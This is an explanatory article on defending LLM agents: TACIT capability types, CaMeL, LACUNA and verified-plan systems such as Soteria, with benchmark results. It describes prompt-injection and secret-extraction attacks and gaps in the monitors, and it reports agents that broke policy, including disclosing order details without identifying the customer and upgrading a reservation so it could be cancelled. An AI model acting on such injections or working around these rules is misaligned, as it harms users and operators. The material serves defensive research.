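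The function `chat` sends the changes to a second language model that the lawyer trusts, perhaps one on her own computer. That model has no tools, and its summary stays wrapped, including in later turns of the conversation. If the agent prints the summary, the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the real text goes to a separate channel that only the user can read.

If one of the contracts contains instructions aimed at an AI reader, those instructions reach the local model but not the cloud model. The local model may then write a misleading summary, but it cannot send the contract to anyone.

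### Closing the gaps in Scala

Ordinary Scala has features that get around the type checker. A type cast makes the compiler treat a value as if it had another type, and reflection lets a program look up functions by name while it runs. TACIT compiles agents' code in safe mode, a subset of Scala that forbids unchecked casts and reflection. Code in safe mode can call a library function only if the function follows the same rules or a programmer has marked it as safe.

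Errors need separate treatment because an error message can contain secret text. The compiler can't rule out errors such as running out of memory, so TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other value.

Capability types offer no protection if the agent can bypass Scala. The GitHub page for lampepfl's *TACIT* therefore advises users to switch off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web.

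### Leaks with and without classified types

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a directory of access keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of ten prompt injections, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for secrets, either openly or while posing as someone with authority. They ran all 131 trials with two models, both with and without the `Classified` wrapper. A trial counted as leak-free if no secret appeared in the agent's output. The figures for completed tasks cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks.

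| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without | Task completed, with wrapper | Task completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection but revealed secrets to two users who posed as an authority. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in three injection trials and in eight of the 11 trials with a malicious user. Newer models may resist better. With the wrapper, the choice of model shouldn't matter, because the compiler applies the same rules to code from any model. The 131 trials mainly test whether the developers implemented those rules correctly, so their small number matters less than it would for a filter that tries to recognise attacks.

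Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly completed more tasks with the wrapper than without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup caused the difference, because the model often exceeded its time or turn limit and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. The difference is therefore poor evidence that classified types make an agent more capable.

### The cost of writing Scala

Odersky and colleagues compared Scala programs to ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The three models they tested solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more of the tasks with Scala, even though models have seen little Scala with capture checking. The researchers attribute the improvement to typed results and the compiler's error messages, which give the model clearer information.

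On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 (41.7%) with TACIT and 130 (43.3%) without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Failed compilations added little overhead on τ²-bench. Depending on the model and domain, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed a retry, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Compiling a typical program took less than a second.

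However, the airline and shop tools return ordinary data, which the agent can read. The τ²-bench results therefore measure the effort of writing Scala, but not the difficulty of working with data that the agent can't see. AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, is a better test of that difficulty. CaMeL, the main alternative to TACIT, also has results on it.

### CaMeL and run-time labels

Debenedetti and co-authors published CaMeL in 2025. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

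This is a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and passes them on to everything computed from the data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a tool call may go ahead only if the labels of the tool and of each argument are at or below the level the policy sets. Suppose the labels are "public" and "secret", and the policy for emails to outsiders allows only public text. The contract is secret, so a sentence copied from it is secret too, and the interpreter blocks an email containing that sentence. A second label can record whether data are trustworthy, so a policy can block a payment to an account number taken from a web page. FIDES, the planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tracks both kinds of label.

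Secrets can also leak through a program's choices. A plan could send "yes" if the contract mentions a merger and "no" otherwise. Both words are public, but the choice between them reveals whether the contract mentions a merger. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, which handles this by labelling everything that happens between where the plan branches and where the branches meet again. TACIT needs no extra rule, because code that branches on the contract's text has to be inside a pure function, which can't send either word.

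CaMeL tracks data while a plan runs, whereas TACIT checks what code can do before running it. A run-time check can use actual values, so it can allow an email to a colleague and block the same email to a stranger. TACIT's type checker treats both addresses as text, so its library would have to check them at run time. However, TACIT allows for the possibility that the agent's model is working for an attacker, while CaMeL trusts the model that writes the plan.

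CaMeL and TACIT also have different drawbacks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that run-time tracking slows agents down substantially. CaMeL also requires plans to be written in a small subset of Python. According to Odersky and colleagues, the model can't define its own functions in this subset. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even this subset has features that make strong guarantees difficult, such as types known only at run time. TACIT's checks happen during compilation. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking took up less than 15% of the compilation time for Scala's standard library.

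AgentDojo covers banking, office work, the chat service Slack and travel. The table shows the share of user tasks that each system completed. Odersky and colleagues took CaMeL's figures from the CaMeL paper.

| Model | System | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
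| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 28 percentage points more of the office tasks than TACIT and 21 points more of the Slack tasks, so Odersky and colleagues are generous to TACIT when they describe the two systems as comparable. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two were close except in travel, where CaMeL almost always failed. Hiding data from the agent may well reduce task completion more than the τ²-bench results suggest.

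Of 1,926 injection trials, one succeeded against each system. In TACIT's case, the user asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel among the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, since their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. The type system did enforce that policy, but the attacker's recommendation still reached a person who might follow it.

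### LACUNA and other successors

In TACIT, the agent must write the function for `map` before anyone has looked at the hidden text, so the function can't adapt to its contents. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A LACUNA program can contain the call `agent[T](task)`, which marks a gap that a model fills with code when the program reaches it. The code must produce a value of type T, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it there. If the gap is inside a pure function, a trusted local model can read the contract and write code to suit it, but that code still can't send the contract's text anywhere.

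Zhao and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with the same two models. Eight of 1,898 injections succeeded, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They note that the types don't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

LACUNA also did worse than ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". Weak models have particular trouble. The compiler rejected 89% of the programs that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for telecom tasks. The rejected programs could do no harm, but most of the agent's turns made no progress.

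*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which extends the run-time approach to several agents working together. Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so the data don't end up among the receiving agent's instructions.

All the measurements of TACIT and LACUNA above come from the group that built them, at the Swiss university EPFL. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026) announces CapybaraClaw, an agent that EPFL and the company VirtusLab are building on TACIT. It also mentions exercises that used frontier AI to look for ways to break TACIT, but gives no results. Published results from attackers outside the project would be much more informative than another round of prepared injections.

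### What the types leave unprotected

Capability types limit what an agent's program can do, whatever the model's weights are, but they don't make the program correct. An agent that summarises the wrong contract or misstates a clause still passes every type check.

The types also don't cover timing. A pure function can take longer if the contract contains a certain word, and anyone who can measure the delay learns one bit about the text. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee.

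External commands are a larger gap. If a program may run `git`, the compiler cannot check what `git` does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only short lists of specific commands, and sandboxing the whole system where security is critical.

The wrapper also protects only secrecy. Glama's *TACIT* page, which reproduces the project's README, warns that by default an agent can overwrite a classified file with any content, even if that file controls who may log in to the computer. Operators can turn this off.

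The trusted base includes the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code and the local model. The core type system behind capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but safe mode does not yet. Safe mode is still experimental, and TACIT also relies on a simpler program that searches the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Capture checking is still developing too. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) report in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* that it could not refer to kinds of capabilities, for example to exclude all those tied to a single thread. This kept parts of Scala's standard library outside capture checking until the researchers added such categories.

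### Who writes the permissions

In TACIT, whoever writes the library, or the typed interface to a set of tools, must decide which actions need a capability. The shared library has about 1,000 lines, and the airline and shop interfaces have a few hundred lines each. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can help write the interfaces, provided that people review them.

In the AgentDojo banking interface, the function `sendMoney` takes a recipient and an amount but no capability, an important choice that a reviewer could easily miss. The agent's instructions also explain when side effects happen inside functions passed to `map`. The compiler therefore seems to treat a payment as pure. The agent may need this to pay a bill that it isn't allowed to read, but a false account number in the bill could then redirect the money. The type checker would not reject this payment, because it enforces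 only the distinctions declared in the interface.

Someone also has to decide which data are secret. By default, TACIT wraps files in common places for keys and passwords, such as `.ssh` and `.env`. A password in an ordinary text file gets no protection unless the operator adds that file to the list. But VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* warns that hiding too much makes agents much less useful, because their usefulness comes from reading and understanding files and emails.

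For each task, the agent's own code lists the directories, commands and hosts it requests permission to use, and the operator can set outer limits on each. According to the README, directories are limited to the server's working directory unless the operator changes this. But if the operator sets no limit on hosts, the only limit is the list in the agent's own code. The version on Glama's page can also send classified data to a permitted host, for example to log in to a service with a secret key. The operator therefore has to set a narrow list of hosts to keep such data confidential.

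Zhao and colleagues point out that the type system enforces narrow permissions but can't determine what they should be. In their AgentDojo test, they could give each agent only the capabilities its task required because they knew the tasks in advance. An office worker who wants an agent to "sort out my inbox" doesn't know which permissions it will need, and granting all of them is easier than finding out.

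TACIT's developers also offer ATC, a ready-made coding agent that denies everything by default and asks for temporary permissions as it works. This keeps each permission small but brings back frequent approval requests, which Odersky and colleagues note people tend to ignore.

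## Tool contracts and verified plans for agents

A capability to cancel airline reservations lets an agent make forbidden cancellations as well as allowed ones. The airline may, for example, allow a cancellation only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. Developers can attach such conditions to tool calls and have an ordinary program check each call before the tool runs. The check doesn't depend on the model's weights.

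### Rules for a single call

A tool contract has a precondition on the tool's arguments and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and return a confirmation number.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules about agents' actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule is triggered by a money transfer. If the recipient isn't a family member, the rule pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. In tests with agents that run code, such rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions and added only milliseconds. The language has no operators for "before" and "after", though a programmer can write a custom condition that searches the agent's history.

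*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends contracts to whole sessions, with preconditions, invariants, limits on actions and recovery steps. These contracts require only that, with probability at least p, deviations stay within a tolerance δ and the agent recovers within k steps. With p = 0.95, one session in 20 may break the contract. That failure rate is reasonable for a rule about polite tone but not for a limit on refunds. In tests with seven models, agents complied with the hard constraints 88–100% of the time.

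### Rules about order

Many policies concern the sequence of calls. A shop's agent, for example, should identify a customer before it opens an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer wanted to return a camera. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer, although a second model was checking its actions.

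The Agent-C system prevents this with a rule about `get_order_details`. The agent may call this tool only if an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` found a user and that user owns the order. Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database, because the call history may not show who owns the order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. A constrained decoder applies the same test to unfinished text. Agent-C raised the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy from 93% to 100% for retail and from 70% to 100% for airlines, and the model completed slightly more tasks.

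*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses a temporal logic with the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", as well as counters. Its contracts have assumptions and guarantees, like those for the car's camera and brakes. If a service that should supply valid refund limits fails to do so, ContrAgent reports a fault in the environment rather than in the agent. The table shows which kinds of rules each language supports directly.

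| Rule | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund is at most $42 | yes | yes | yes |
| A refund comes only after a policy check | no | yes | yes |
| After writing a file, the agent reads it back | no | yes | yes |
| The very next action after a trigger is a certain call | no | no | yes |
| The agent makes at most two transfers | no | no | yes |

An agent breaks the rule about reading a file back by finishing without the required call, so ContrAgent can't enforce the rule by blocking calls. Instead, it reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of a session and records a violation if the agent still doesn't act.

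### A cancellation plan with a missing check

All these systems check one call at a time, so the rules may block an agent halfway through a task. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a complete plan, and a verifier checks it against a company's policy before any tool runs. TACIT also checks programs in advance, but against capabilities.

A plan consists of states. In each state, the agent makes at most one tool call and then moves to another state, which can depend on earlier results. One of He and colleagues' examples is a plan for cancelling a reservation, shown here in simplified notation:

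```
LOOKUP:       resv = call(Get-Resv, rid)             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = call(Hours-Diff, resv.ts, time)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                           -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                              -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    call(Cancel-Resv, rid, reason)         -> DONE
```

The plan looks up the reservation, computes its age in hours and cancels it if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours. But the policy also requires that, before every call to `Cancel-Resv`, a call to `No-Flown` for the same reservation has returned "true".

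Soteria translates the plan into the verification language Dafny and adds variables used only in the proof, including a step counter and a call log for each tool the rules mention. At the end of every path through the plan, Dafny must prove that each entry in the cancellation log has a matching earlier entry in the `No-Flown` log.

For a ten-hour-old booking, the plan ends at DONE with one entry in the cancellation log and none in the `No-Flown` log. The required statement is false, so Dafny reports an error. Soteria returns the error to the model, which writes a new plan. No tool has run yet, so the reservation is unchanged.

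The repaired plan must call `No-Flown` and stop if the result is "false", because the rule requires the result "true".

Dafny also checks that each tool's precondition follows from what the plan has established so far, and that the plan never gets stuck. For example, if the conditions in CHECK_RULES were `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, a booking exactly 24 hours old would satisfy neither, and Soteria would reject the plan.

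Long plans are hard for a model to get right, so Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and Dafny then verifies the larger plan using only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed retries with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

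The proof assumes that the tools meet their contracts. If `No-Flown` returned "true" for a passenger who had already flown, the plan would pass and the airline would cancel a used ticket. Soteria also rejects plans with loops.

### Checking calls while the plan runs

By default, the model that carries out the plan can depart from it. Soteria shows the model the remaining steps but lets it choose its own calls, so it can look up another reservation if the passenger asks about one. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan.

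In the default mode, a monitor adds each proposed call to the history and evaluates the rules on the result. If the model proposes a cancellation before calling `No-Flown`, the monitor blocks it and reports the missing check. The model can then call `No-Flown` and retry the cancellation. The monitor checks only one actual history, so it needs no solver and takes very little time. It also protects the user when Dafny can't verify the whole plan and Soteria uses the best partly verified plan it has.

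### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 Toolathlon tasks, which involve long sequences of work with files and documents. They used four models and compared Soteria with unguarded agents, AgentSpec, Bhardwaj's contracts and NeMo Guardrails, in which a second model judges each call.

Soteria's agents broke no rules on any benchmark with any model, a conformance rate of 100%, while the highest rate for any other method was 93%. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

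| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without guardrails, rules ignored | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Success without guardrails | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Best success among the other methods | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Success with Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task without guardrails | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task with Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

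Soteria costs more on the airline and retail tasks because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and that plan also helps the agent avoid some wasted steps.

Results on Toolathlon were less favourable. Success with Soteria ranged from 9.3% to 18.6% across the four models. The unguarded Opus agent completed 13 of the 43 tasks and the Soteria agent completed eight. The unguarded agent broke a rule in eight of its 13 completed tasks, so those eight don't count as successes. But some of these rules are only good habits, such as listing a directory before writing a file. A user who cares mainly about the finished document might prefer the unguarded agent.

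### Verified plans without the monitor

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks, using two of the smaller models.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
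| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of the tasks, although nearly all of its plans passed verification in the separate test. Most of its violations therefore probably came from departing from a correct plan. The monitor removed the remaining violations.

The experiment doesn't test the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plans add beyond the monitor. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, which also blocks calls. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, average success was 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals, but conformance was 100% with Soteria and 91.2% with AgentSpec. Soteria had three planning retries in these runs, compared with eight in the main test.

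Plans seem to have helped Opus much more. On retail tasks that required a change to an order, the unguarded agent attempted the right kind of change 57% of the time, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a human. With Soteria, it always attempted the change. But Soteria also had its library of procedures, while the other methods had only the written policy. The models also ran at low reasoning effort where that setting existed. The clear instructions in the procedures may have helped more than the proofs, since verification by itself barely raised success for the smaller models.

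### What 100% conformance measures

The 100% figure covers 98 rules that Soteria enforces. For a rule such as "check the flown status before cancelling", the monitor blocks exactly the calls that would count as violations. A working monitor should therefore produce perfect conformance, and the test mainly confirms that He and colleagues built it correctly. The result is more informative for the two Toolathlon rules about reading a file back, because the model had to make the required call itself. The other methods' violations show how often agents break these rules when nothing reliably stops them.

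He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is sensible, but it means the rules still contained errors after a person had compared them with the policy. The researchers also finalized the rules only after seeing how the agents behaved. A company that adopts the method would have to find such errors in its own records, perhaps after they had affected customers.

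The rules listed in the paper still appear to have gaps. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount regardless of the flight's status. For three passengers on a delayed flight, the correct payment is $150, yet the formula would also accept $300.

Another gap involves a sequence of allowed steps. In one test, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their rules allow both cabin changes and the cancellation of business-class reservations. An agent could therefore make the same upgrade, look the reservation up again, check the flown status and cancel it without breaking any listed rule.

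The choice of rules can also change the conformance rate drastically. Xiao and colleagues derived 37 rules from the policies of τ²-bench, including one that forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. Soteria's list doesn't include the rule, and breaking it probably does little harm. But when it was counted, Claude 3.7 completed no task in all four attempts without a violation, compared with 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the domain, when it was left out.

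More serious omissions can let unsafe behaviour through. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken an organisation's procedures, and their contracts caught about 75%. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining quarter to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

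### From written policy to formal rules

Language models can do much of the translation. For Soteria, a model drafted the rules, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark. ContrAgent translates each formula back into English for a person to review and looks for conflicting rules. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) derives enforceable constraints from the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents.

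Missed hazards were a bigger problem than false alarms in the AgentSpec tests. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. In a similar test for self-driving cars, the generated rules kept the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules for Agent-C. An agent using the generated rules matched one using handwritten rules, with 100% conformance and 42.11% of tasks completed. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks, but these evidently didn't stop the agent from doing useful work.

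Some requirements concern events that a record of tool calls doesn't contain, such as the customer's agreement to a change. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that only records the customer's approval. A rule can then require this call before the agent changes an order. But the agent's model makes the call, so it can satisfy the rule without approval if it misreads a customer's reply as a "yes". None of Soteria's airline and retail rules cover approval.

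### Policy languages on commercial platforms

Many descriptions of what an agent may do aren't backed by such checks. Agents that use the A2A protocol publish "agent cards", which list their abilities. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that these cards help other agents find the right partner but don't stop an agent from doing things they don't list. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025), each agent's contract lists only the documents it needs and those it must produce, so a code reviewer could meet its contract with a useless review.

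At least one large commercial platform enforces formal policies on tool calls. In December 2025, Amazon announced that Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, would check tool calls against policies in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Customers can write the policies in Cedar or have the service generate them from plain English.

A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who makes it, the action, the resource it affects and other data supplied with the request. It can limit refunds to $42, like the rules for single calls above. But Cedar keeps no history of earlier requests, so to enforce "refund only after approval", the platform has to record the approval and include it in the data for the refund request.
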